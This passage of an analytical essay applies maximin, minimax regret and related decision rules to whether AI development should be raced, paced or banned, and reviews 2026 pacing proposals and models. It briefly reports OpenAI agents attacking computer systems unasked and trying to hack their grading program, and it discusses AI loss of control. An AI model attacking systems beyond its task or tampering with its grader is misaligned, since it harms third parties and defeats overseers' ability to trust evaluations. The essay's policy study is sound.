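One way to deal with this and still apply maximin to AI is to reinterpret the condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Jonathan Aldred, on which "caring little" for the gains means that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. A person could then care a great deal about curing cancer and still meet the second condition, because no number of cures makes up for extinction. But anyone who finds extinction unacceptable in this absolute sense meets the condition automatically, so it no longer serves its purpose of testing whether the precaution sacrifices too much.

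In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Rush Stewart (2025) is sceptical of a related defence of precaution. Peterson had proved that choosing the option less likely to end in catastrophe conflicts with other conditions of rational choice. Defenders of precaution hoped that this proof would not apply when likelihoods and values are hard to compare. Stewart's example is slowing AI research, which might help prevent extinction or might delay great improvements in millions of lives. It is hard to say how likely each result is or how to compare their value. Stewart proves that the conflict remains even if some values and some likelihoods cannot be compared. The proof doesn't directly affect maximin, which uses no likelihoods, but it suggests that incomparable values are a weaker defence of precaution than they seem.

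A more promising way to meet the second condition is to narrow the ban so that it gives up less. Suppose it covered only superintelligence, as the 2025 Statement proposes, and specialised systems still delivered 70 of the 100 however superintelligence would have turned out. The ban would then guarantee 70, and people could gain at most 30 more without it. They might reasonably care little about that 30 when pursuing it risks losing 1,000.

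Gardiner's principle may also support Pace. If the third column is too unrealistic to count, Pace guarantees 80 and gives up at most 20, while Race could result in −1,000. This case is almost as clear as the choice between $50 and being shot. So the principle fairly easily supports pacing AI, but it supports a full ban only if the third column is realistic, the ban can be enforced and the benefits lost are small.

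### Sunstein's objections and replies

In the abstract of *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. He then lists four situations in which it is attractive:

- The worst cases are very bad and fairly likely.
- The worst cases are very unlikely, but so bad that their expected cost is still large.
- The probabilities have "fat tails", so that very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones.
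- Nobody can assign probabilities at all.

In the first two situations, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already recommend eliminating the worst case, so maximin adds little. The last situation is the one where regulators need such a rule. The publisher's description of *Averting Catastrophe*, a later book by Sunstein, is more favorable to maximin, calling it a rule that "may be necessary" when officials lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate.

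In a 2024 article, Sunstein considers the main objections to maximin. The first is that the rule is trivial when limited by Rawls's conditions. If people can remove a possible catastrophe for a dollar, they should obviously pay the dollar. But in real disputes, precautions are expensive. Following maximin on climate change would mean spending enormous sums immediately, with higher energy prices and probably more unemployment and poverty. Following it on pandemics might mean keeping everyone at home indefinitely. Defenders of maximin then have to drop Rawls's second condition and argue that the rule makes sense even when following it means giving up a great deal, a claim Sunstein considers far from obvious.

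A ban on AI would not be trivial in this way. The objection applies better to undemanding precautions, such as requiring companies to report accidents, which hardly anyone would need maximin to justify.

The second objection, which economists originally made against Rawls, is that maximin requires infinite risk aversion. No gain, however large or likely, can justify making the worst case even slightly worse. In Sunstein's example, one option has a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth and a 0.0001 percent chance of a terrible outcome. The other has a 60 percent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 percent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin requires choosing the second option because its worst case is slightly better, but that choice seems crazy.

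Sunstein rejects this objection because the example relies on probabilities, while maximin is meant for cases of Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown. For all a person knows, a gamble with unknown odds has even odds, so refusing it doesn't show an extreme fear of a one-in-a-million chance. Rawls also replied that even people who enjoy gambling should not stake their basic liberties, because they might lose the freedom to gamble later. That reply works well for extinction, since a society has to survive to take further risks.

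Sunstein does accept a version of the objection for bounded uncertainty, where a probability is known to lie within a range. If the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, a strict maximin rule could require regulators to eliminate that risk, whatever the cost. This concession matters for AI because many people who want strong precautions also estimate the danger. Someone who argues that the chance of extinction is at least 10 percent can't also defend maximin on the ground that no probabilities exist.

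The economist John Harsanyi proposed instead treating every state as equally likely when probabilities are missing. In the original decision table, this gives average results of about −633 for Race, −280 for Pace and 0 for Ban, so Ban wins. With the fourth column, the averages are −450, −190 and −250, so Pace wins. Sunstein thinks the assumption of equal chances is arbitrary. One reason to agree is that adding the fourth column gives the new catastrophe a probability of 25 percent, though we have learned nothing about how likely it is.

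### The exhausted budget

Sunstein's most practical worry concerns a society that faces many hazards. Suppose it faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability. It also faces the same number of hazards with known probabilities, from 1 to 90 percent, and outcomes that range from bad to extremely bad but are not catastrophic. Eliminating any one hazard is expensive. Under maximin, the society should spend whatever it takes to eliminate the possible catastrophes. After eliminating even one of them, it might have no money left to prevent an extremely bad outcome that has a 90 percent chance of happening.

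The example assumes that the society considers each catastrophe separately. Suppose instead that it considers ten possible catastrophes together, all equally bad, and has enough money to eliminate only one. The worst case is the same whether it eliminates one of them or none. Maximin then gives no reason to spend anything on catastrophes, just as it gave no reason to prefer one policy when we added the fourth column. A government that used maximin for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war could therefore end up spending everything it had or having no guidance, depending on how it divided up the decision.

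Defenders of maximin could reply that they never meant it for setting a whole budget. Rawls and Gardiner both restrict the rule, and a society that would become poor by following it does not meet the second condition. That reply is fair, but a ban on AI might also leave a society poorer. If AI would have brought wealth and better medicine, a society without it would have less to spend on other dangers.

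### Two questions instead of a rule

Sunstein concludes that whether to use maximin should depend largely on how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and on what we lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often estimate both without knowing any probabilities.

Suppose one option yields 10 at best and −5 at worst, and another yields 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin picks the first. That is probably a mistake if the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial and the difference between 10 and 15 is large, but maximin looks much better if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death. In another of Sunstein's examples, a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or net losses of $10 million. Maximin would require banning it, but a country that can easily afford to lose $10 million might prefer the opposite rule, *maximax*, which picks the option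 with the best possible outcome.

These comparisons require us to know roughly how much better or worse each outcome is, not just how the outcomes rank. Sunstein calls the result a crude form of cost-benefit balancing. It avoids maximin's worst mistakes but loses its main advantage, which is that maximin needs only a ranking.

In the original decision table, the worst case under Pace or Race is 1,000 below the worst case under Ban. Choosing Ban gives up at most 100, so maximin seems reasonable. If the benefits of AI were worth 2,000 instead of 100, Ban would give up more than it could save, and the case for maximin would be weak. Someone who favours maximin for AI therefore has to address the size of the benefits.

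Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when the worst case under one option is much worse than under the other, the possible gains are similar, and following the rule does not cause extremely large losses. Only the first condition clearly holds for AI. He accepts that no simple rule works for the hardest cases, which require judgment that decision theory can't provide.

He himself considers strong protective measures reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. He writes that such measures will help us sleep better, and that if we take too many precautions, "well, so be it". This is surprisingly relaxed after so much attention to the downsides of precautions, since unnecessary precautions against AI could themselves lead to deaths. He also does not say which measures he has in mind,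 and both Pace and Ban would count as strong protective measures.

### Rules between the worst case and the average

Several rules give extra weight to the worst case without ignoring everything else. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested combining each option's worst and best outcomes, with a weight α on the worst and 1 − α on the best. This is maximin if α is 1 and maximax if α is 0. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) proposed *maxmin expected utility* for people who can give a range of probabilities but no single estimate. Those people calculate each option's average result under every set of probabilities in the range, then choose the option whose lowest average is highest. The wider the range, the closer this comes to maximin. Stewart counts both rules as expressing precaution, although the Hurwicz rule does so only in some settings.

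On the original table, the Hurwicz rule gives Race a value of 100 − 1,100α, Pace a value of 80 − 1,080α, and Ban a value of 0. Ban wins if α is above about 0.09, and Race wins if it is lower. Pace never wins, because the rule uses only each option's best and worst outcomes. Pace's worst outcome is the same as Race's and its best is slightly lower, and its great advantage in the middle column doesn't count. With the fourth column, Ban's worst outcome is also −1,000 and its best is still 0, so the rule recommends Race, meaning no special rules for AI, unless α is exactly 1, even though many people would call the rule a sensible compromise between caution and optimism.

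To apply maxmin expected utility, suppose the chance that AI is dangerous unless paced is between 5 and 20 percent, and the chance that it is dangerous however it is built is between 1 and 10 percent. The lowest averages are −230 for Race, −28 for Pace and 0 for Ban, so the rule picks Ban. If the second range ended at 5 percent instead of 10, the lowest average for Pace would be 26, and the rule would pick Pace. If we keep the original ranges and give the fourth column a chance of up to 5 percent, the lowest average for Ban falls to −50, and the rule again picks Pace.

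| Rule | Original three columns | With the fourth column |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Ban | Three-way tie |
| Leximin | Ban | Pace |
| Equal probabilities | Ban | Pace |
| Hurwicz | Ban if α is above about 0.09, otherwise Race | Race, unless α is 1 |
| Maxmin expected utility, with the original ranges | Ban | Pace |

All of these rules are for cases where probabilities are missing. But someone might give extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes these two motives, ambiguity aversion and risk avoidance, and argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for a precautionary principle.

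In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), the philosopher Lara Buchak works out a rule of this second type for climate policy. She argues that reasonable people differ in how much weight they give to worse outcomes, and that no argument can show that one of these attitudes is correct. Her rule is that when we choose for people whose attitudes we don't know, such as future generations, we should give worse outcomes as much weight as any reasonable person would. The rule still counts better outcomes, so it can reject a precaution that gives up too much of them.

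In one example, Buchak illustrates a cautious attitude by squaring the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. If *p* is the chance that AI is dangerous however it is built, the value of Pace in the original table becomes −1,000 + 1,080(1 − *p*)². Ban is then better than Pace once *p* exceeds about 3.8 percent, roughly half the earlier 7.4 percent threshold for someone who averages the outcomes. If Pace yielded 800 instead of 80 in the first two columns, even the cautious chooser would prefer it to Ban until *p* reached about 25 percent, but a maximin chooser would still pick Ban.

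## Worst-case rules that limit the speed of AI development

Ban was the maximin choice in the original decision table because Pace ends at −1,000 if AI is dangerous however it is built. But that entry is based on the assumption that governments choose a policy once and never revise it. Suppose instead that developers under Pace would always discover an incurable danger before anything irreversible happened, and that governments would then stop them. Pace would then yield 80, 80 and 0, while Ban would still yield 0 in every column. Their worst cases would be equal and Pace would do better in the other two columns, so even a very cautious government would have no reason to prefer Ban.

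If there is any chance that the warning comes too late, the worst case for Pace is −1,000 again and strict maximin selects Ban again. Two economic models from 2026 avoid that result by applying worst-case reasoning to only part of what the regulator doesn't know.

### Learning by scaling and learning by waiting

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish two ways for society to learn whether a technology is dangerous. Society can scale the technology up and observe the effects, but it cannot undo the scaling if they are harmful. It can also wait, because some side effects become visible only with time, but waiting delays the benefits. Earlier models, including their own *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), dealt with only one kind of learning at a time.

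In the new model, the technology is either good or harmful. Its level starts at zero and can never fall. A higher level increases society's gains from a good technology and its losses from a harmful one. A firm decides how quickly to raise the level. It knows at least as much about the danger as the regulator does. Relative to losses, it values gains at least as much as society does, because it may keep much of the profit and suffer little of the damage.

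The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or how far the firm's interests differ from society's. The regulator can use taxes, subsidies, bans or any mix of these, and it wants the policy with the best guaranteed result.

The best policy is an *adaptive speed limit*, which caps the level of the technology at each date. The firm may choose any level up to the cap without charge. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale the technology if it ran the project itself with only its own information. Reassuring evidence lets the cap rise faster, and alarming evidence can freeze it.

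### Why the cap gives the best guarantee

Under Theorem 1, no other policy guarantees a better result, regardless of what the firm learns or how lopsided its interests are.

The first half shows that no policy can guarantee a better result than the regulator could achieve by running the project itself. The regulator has to allow for the possibility that the firm knows no more than the regulator does. In that case, the regulator can't use a tax to take advantage of the firm's extra knowledge, because there is none, and the best possible result is the path the regulator would have chosen itself.

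The second half shows that the cap never does worse than this. If a firm always scales up to the cap, it follows the regulator's path exactly. If it stays below the cap, it must have a reason, such as private bad news or a wish to see more evidence before taking an irreversible step. Since the firm is at least as eager as society to scale up, a reason strong enough to hold it back would also be strong enough for society, so going slower than the cap can only help on average.

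A tax is less reliable because a firm that expects to gain enough will pay it and carry on.

A government may later want to rewrite a rule that looked good when it was adopted, and firms that expect this will act accordingly. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule *time-consistent* if, whatever has happened so far, no replacement would do at least as well in every case and better in some. They prove in Theorem 2 that if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best guarantee.

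Any rule with that guarantee must impose the same cap and let the firm reach it without a net penalty. It could differ only in its payments below the cap, for instance by charging the firm less as it gets closer. But that would push the firm towards the cap even when it had reasons to stop early, and the regulator would do better to remove the incentive. The plain cap is the only such rule that the regulator could not improve in this way. This is useful for AI policy because no legislature can bind its successors.

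### The worst case does not include the danger itself

The worst case in the "best worst-case guarantee" covers what the firm learns and what it wants. The regulator still assigns a probability to the technology being harmful and sets the cap by weighing expected gains against expected losses, so the guarantee is not maximin applied to AI catastrophe. If the worst case also covered the danger, the rule would be never to scale the technology, unless waiting alone could settle whether it was harmful.

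A regulator who takes the probability of harm into account can still arrive at a ban. Suppose AI at full scale yields 100 if it is good and −1,000 if it is harmful, the only choice is between full scale and nothing, and nobody can learn anything further. The regulator should then set the cap at zero forever if the chance of harm is above about 9 percent, the same threshold as in the earlier example where one error was ten times as bad as the other.

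The answer changes if the regulator can learn more by waiting. Suppose the chance of harm is 20 percent, and waiting a year would reveal whether the harm would occur but reduce the benefits from 100 to 80. The regulator should set the cap at zero for the year, then lift it if development proves safe or make it permanent if not. The expected result is 64 (80 percent of 80), compared with 0 for a permanent ban and −120 for going ahead at once.

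The speed limit therefore belongs with the weak precautionary principle. It applies before harm is proven, but it allows large enough benefits from the technology to outweigh the risk. Someone who regards AI catastrophe as a case of Knightian uncertainty, where probabilities cannot be assigned, cannot calculate where to set the limit.

In the basic model, a harmful technology stays harmful, and slowing down helps only because people may find out about the harm in time to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo also describe a version in which safety research or new institutions can make a harmful technology good while society waits. This is like the middle column of the decision table, where pacing makes AI safe. An adaptive speed limit is still the best rule in this version, but with a different cap.

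The model has only one firm and no foreign rival, and the regulator can see how far the firm has scaled. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for progress

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks whether a government can guarantee limits on both risk and delay. The monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of control, would have to stay below a ceiling, and no stage of AI progress could arrive more than a set number of months late, so that a rival cannot take the lead. Whether both are possible depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

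In Gan's model, a lab divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The hazard, or rate of catastrophe per month, is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

Here F is the capability of the lab's best model and S is the lab's stock of safety knowledge. h(F) is the danger of operating such a model, which lasts as long as the model does. k(F) is the danger of each step to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows. Adding about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves both dangers.

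Slowing down therefore adds a risk that supporters of speed limits can easily miss. The lab takes the same steps towards stronger AI systems, so the total danger from those steps stays the same, but it operates dangerous systems for more months. In this model, a slowdown that produces no safety knowledge makes catastrophe more likely.

Gan works through a scenario based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policy. The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The deadline allows another 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

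| Quantity in the scenario | Value |
|---|---|
| Hazard rate of operating the final model, with no safety knowledge | 2.82 a month |
| Ceiling on the hazard rate | 0.0492 a month |
| Reduction needed | About 57 times, or 5.8 halvings |
| Time for one halving, with all computing power on safety | 2.9 months |
| Least time needed for all the halvings | 17.2 months |
| Time available | 30 months |

(The 17.2 months comes from unrounded figures.)

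The work fits into the time available if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it were less than 57 percent as productive, the halvings would take more than 30 months, and no policy could keep both promises. The 57 percent figure is a minimum for any policy, because it leaves no computing power for building the more capable models.

Gan then describes a policy that comes fairly close to the minimum. For the first 12 months, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original 18-month development path, a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after a year the lab has four times as much. Research that would have taken half of its computing power now takes an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. Under this policy, the lab keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed.

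At that productivity, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. The 75 percent chance at full speed is not quite comparable, because it assumes the higher, original productivity. Customers get no AI services until month 30, so they lose 13 percent of the services' value over five years and all of it over the first two. If safety research is as productive as Gan first assumes, the policy of this kind with the smallest loss needs only 7.5 months of initial learning, and customers lose 4.1 percent.

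The 8 percent chance of catastrophe comes from a policy that keeps the hazard well below the ceiling for most of the period and reaches it only at the end. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for all 30 months, the chance would be about 77 percent, no better than at full speed. A monthly cap that sounds strict can therefore permit a great deal of risk if companies use all of it. Taleb and colleagues made the same point about repeated risks in their argument about ruin.

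### Judgments, not measurements

Gan says the scenario's numbers are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan derived the assumed productivity of safety research from another of the project's judgments, that outside risk assessors and a government cap could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. To do so, Gan had to interpret that regime as a year-long pause at the start. Gan also chose the ceiling so that, at the assumed productivity, a lab that slowed just enough to obey it would use exactly the 12 months of delay, so we should expect the ceiling and the deadline to be roughly compatible.

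Many people put the risk far below 75 percent, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Using a lower estimate does not change how productive safety research must be, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

The most debatable assumption is that safety knowledge gained from early models still protects people from later ones. If half of this knowledge became useless as AI advanced, Gan's policy would require safety research to be 2.2 times as productive as the theoretical minimum, instead of 1.2 times. Advocates of strong precaution often claim that experience with weaker systems is a poor guide to stronger ones. If they are right, a year of early safety research provides much less protection than the scenario suggests.

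Gan also needs to assume a lowest plausible productivity for safety research, because if the research might achieve almost nothing, no useful ceiling can be guaranteed by any deadline. So Gan, like Koh and Sanguanmoo, avoids the extreme conclusions of maximin by ruling out some possibilities. Within those bounds, Gan's approach, which never converts lives into the value of services, resembles Druzin and colleagues' cost-effectiveness test because it takes the acceptable danger as given.

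The scenario does give one reason to slow down early. A regulator who waited for obvious danger might act too late for a pause to help. At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of development. A pause that moves capability research into safety work reduces the total risk if it starts before about month 17. A later pause adds risk, because the existing model is already very dangerous and little development remains that the new safety knowledge could make safer.

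### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. They wanted governments to have the option of slowing down, but did not ask them to slow down yet.

In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for people to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider the 2023 call for a pause premature, since people learned a great deal from further scaling without significant harm.

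Amodei changed his mind after AI began to speed up the research that produces the next generation of AI, and after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. He argues that models are now worth studying closely, and that an extra year or two before the critical stage could greatly reduce the risk.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. The most specific limit is a waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The government could also block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible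 and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes safe AI is possible.

Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

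The waiting period is a form of weak precaution. It applies to every major new model without proof of danger, imposes little burden, and requires no proof of safety before the company proceeds. It also resembles an adaptive speed limit, since an agency could lengthen it as evidence came in. Anthropic's version lacks an important part of Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule because the company sets its own limit. Their guarantee comes from a cap that reflects how society weighs gains and losses, and it assumes the firm may weigh them differently.

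The AI Futures Project published a stricter option in August. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways to slow American companies: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, a delay of perhaps nine months before companies use new models for AI research, and a maximum level of risk. In its example of a maximum, each company must keep the existential risk it creates below 1 percent per month, as judged by third-party assessors.

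This is close to the strong precautionary principle, because a company that cannot satisfy the assessors may not proceed, but it is less strict than the super-strong version. A 1 percent limit is also less cautious than it sounds, because if three companies each took the full 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, and the risks were independent, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 42 percent.

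### How much delay the proposals would buy

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate the effect of Amodei's measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that a six-week delay to one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is short because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

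Waiting periods slow AI development more, but research again continues, using the best model that has already completed its waiting period. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that this model is only slightly behind the newest one. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would instead cap the share of computing power that goes to capability research at 15 percent.

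| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 37 days to superintelligence | Lifland; Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
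| 15 percent cap on computing power for capability research | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

These figures all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. Still, Amodei wants to gain a year or two, and by these estimates his proposed wait would gain only a few months unless the agency greatly extended it.

### The critics' answers

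Many critics think that slowing down is not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver must stop, and says Amodei is offering to slow to about 85 km/h. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly calls Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate".

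Driving slowly through the fog helps if the driver can see the edge in time to brake. Amodei thinks studying today's models will clear enough of the fog for that, while Häggström sees no sign that anyone knows where the edge is.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then seek an international agreement, because he expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He aims to prevent dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, which is strong precaution. But if negotiations fail and China is determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume research, as slowly as it can without losing. The Wingspread text contains no such exception, which Lifland justifies by comparing two dangers.

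The 1 percent ceiling has also lost support within the group that suggested it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model that could do great harm is safe. Assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments under heavy commercial pressure, and dangerous work might continue with their approval. Checks on each new model would also miss other dangers, such as a hostile state stealing a company's methods. Westover prefers simpler limits for now, such as forbidding companies to use models less than six months old for AI research. This is a reasonable response to the measurement problem, since an inspector can check a model's age much more easily than its chance of causing extinction.

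Other critics worry about vague proposals or about stopping development at all. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) prefers pacing to a pause but complains that its meaning is unsettled, so opponents attack proposals nobody made and supporters promise benefits that may not arrive.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to restart after a pause. A temporary halt could then become permanent, and the pseudonymous blogger considers a future without superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In the decision table, this would mean that a pause intended as a form of Pace ends up as Ban. The argument has much less force against a waiting period, during which companies can keep selling their products and training new models.

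## Minimax regret: choosing by the largest avoidable loss

Some critics of pacing AI say pacing would not prevent the disaster, while critics of a halt say a halt would give up too much. Under minimax regret, both complaints describe losses of the same kind, whose sizes can be compared without using probabilities. An option's regret in a given state of the world is how much worse it does than the best option for that state. The rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

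The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, in a review of the book in which Abraham Wald had studied maximin. Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" and complained that people who followed it might go on "behaving as though [they] were in complete ignorance" however many experiments they ran. The economist Charles Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, confirms this for clinical trials. A doctor who uses maximin ignores the trial results, while one who uses minimax regret will, in common kinds of trial, nearly always choose the treatment that did better.

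Manski and Jeff Dominitz also set out the rule in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. The paper is about missing data, such as the answers of people who don't respond to a survey, and recommends no policy on superintelligence. Dominitz and Manski argue that current AI methods are not on course to handle missing data better than people do. They regard maximin, minimax regret and averaging with subjective probabilities as reasonable, and none as more intelligent than the others.

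Proponents of minimax regret expect a decision-maker to start from a realistic list of possible states. Manski uses the phrase "incredible certitude" for strong beliefs without good evidence, and leaving out the state in which AI is dangerous however it is built might be an example. The opposite mistake is to list every conceivable state and so ignore what people do know.

### The rule on the decision table

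Write w(c, s) again for the value of option c in state s, and best(s) for the highest value in that state's column. Minimax regret picks the c that solves

min over c of [ max over s of ( best(s) − w(c, s) ) ].

The best values in the three columns of the original decision table are 100, 80 and 0. Each entry's regret is the best value in its column minus the entry.

| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous unless paced | AI is dangerous however it is built | Largest regret |
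|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 0 | 1,080 | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| **Pace** | 20 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Ban** | 100 | 80 | 0 | 100 |

Under minimax regret, Ban is easily the best option. Its largest possible regret is 100 in missed benefits, while Race and Pace could each end in a disaster that a ban would have prevented.

Maximin also recommends Ban here, but it depends on how bad an outcome is, whereas minimax regret depends only on the part of the loss that another choice would have avoided. Suppose we add a column in which a secret project causes a catastrophe whatever the governments decide, so every option yields −1,000. All three options now tie under maximin. Minimax regret still recommends Ban, because the new column adds no regret when every option has the same result.

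Maximin would break that tie in favour of a ban if the ban made the disaster even slightly milder. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, think it makes little sense to base the whole decision on such a small difference, and they count avoiding this as an attraction of minimax regret.

AI researchers use the same property to train programs on computer-generated mazes. If they choose the mazes on which a program scores worst, they tend to get impossible ones, which teach it nothing. Beukman, Coward and colleagues explain in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) that choosing mazes by regret avoids this, because even a perfect program would fail an impossible maze, so failing one counts as zero regret.

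### When the benefits are large

Minimax regret also depends on the size of AI's benefits, which maximin ignores. Suppose that Race yields 2,000 if AI is safe and that Pace yields 1,600 in each of the first two columns. The largest regrets are then 2,600 for Race, 1,000 for Pace and 2,000 for Ban, so minimax regret favors Pace, while maximin still favors Ban.

More generally, let B be the full benefit of AI and L the loss in a catastrophe, and suppose Pace always gives up a fifth of B. The largest regret for Ban is B. The largest regret for Pace is L or 0.2B, whichever is larger. The largest regret for Race is 0.8B + L, which is always greater than that for Pace. Pace therefore beats Ban exactly when B is greater than L.

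This condition is demanding if the catastrophe is extinction, because the benefits of AI would have to be worth more than everything people would have had without it. Some enthusiasts for superintelligence may believe they are, but for anyone who doesn't, the rule leads to a ban as long as the table has only three columns. Treating the columns as equally likely is less cautious. With L at 1,000, it ranks Pace above Ban once B exceeds 625.

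Adding the fourth column, in which only advanced AI would avert another catastrophe, changes the result even with the original benefits. Ban yields −1,000 there and Race yields 100, so Ban's largest regret rises to 1,100. Pace wins with a largest regret of 1,000, whereas maximin gave a three-way tie. Pace wins whenever the loss from the other catastrophe is greater than 900, so that catastrophe can be slightly less bad than an AI catastrophe.

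But if Pace were too slow to avert the other catastrophe, its largest regret would rise to 1,100, and minimax regret would favor Race, whose largest regret would be 1,080. The recommendation would then change from Ban in the original table to no special rules for AI, based on a difference of only 20 between invented numbers.

| Version of the table | Race | Pace | Ban | Minimax regret picks | Maximin picks |
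|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,080 | 1,000 | 100 | Ban | Ban |
| Benefits of 2,000 and 1,600 | 2,600 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Pace | Ban |
| Original benefits, fourth column | 1,080 | 1,000 | 1,100 | Pace | Three-way tie |
| The same, but Pace is too slow | 1,080 | 1,100 | 1,100 | Race | Three-way tie |

These results don't depend on how likely each column is. Ban would win in the original table even if the chance that AI is dangerous were one in a billion, so minimax regret needs something like Gardiner's requirement that the outcomes be realistic.

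*Maximin Safety* (2015) mentions an extension of minimax regret for people who can give ranges of probabilities. It compares each option's largest *expected* regret across the probabilities in the range. The ranges used earlier were 5 to 20 percent for AI that is dangerous unless paced and 1 to 10 percent for AI that is dangerous however it is built. With these ranges, the largest expected regrets in the original table are 316 for Race, 117 for Pace and 98 for Ban. Ban wins narrowly, but Pace would win if the second range ended below about 8 percent.

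### A preference for the untried

Manski's work on sentencing in Utah shows another way the two rules differ. Courts there confined 11 percent of a group of young male offenders, and 23 percent of those confined committed no new offence within two years. Of the other 89 percent, 41 percent committed none. Nobody knows how many in either group would have reoffended under the other sentence.

Suppose the state must now treat all such offenders alike. If it confines nobody, the share who do not reoffend must be between about 36 and 47 percent, because the courts have already left most of them unconfined. If it confines everybody, the share could be anywhere from about 3 to 92 percent.

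Maximin picks confining nobody, since 36 is better than 3. Minimax regret picks confining everybody, because that policy could fall short of the alternative by at most 45 percentage points, while confining nobody could fall short by 55. (The calculation counts only new offences and leaves out the harm and expense of confinement.)

Maximin penalises a poorly understood option, while minimax regret can favour it because it might prove much better than the alternatives. This difference matters for AI, whose possible benefits and harms are largely untested.

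If the state could divide the offenders, the minimax regret choice would be to confine 55 percent of them, which would reduce the largest regret to about 25 points. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* recommends this kind of diversification to avoid relying entirely on one option. Diversification offers little protection against a loss of control over AI. If half the world banned advanced AI and the other half raced to build it, a system that escaped control could still kill people everywhere.

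### The menu objection

The statistician Herman Chernoff made the standard objection to minimax regret in 1954. He thought that an option we are going to reject should not affect our choice among the others, a principle known as *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Minimax regret violates this principle because adding an option can change the best value in a column, and therefore the regret of the other options.

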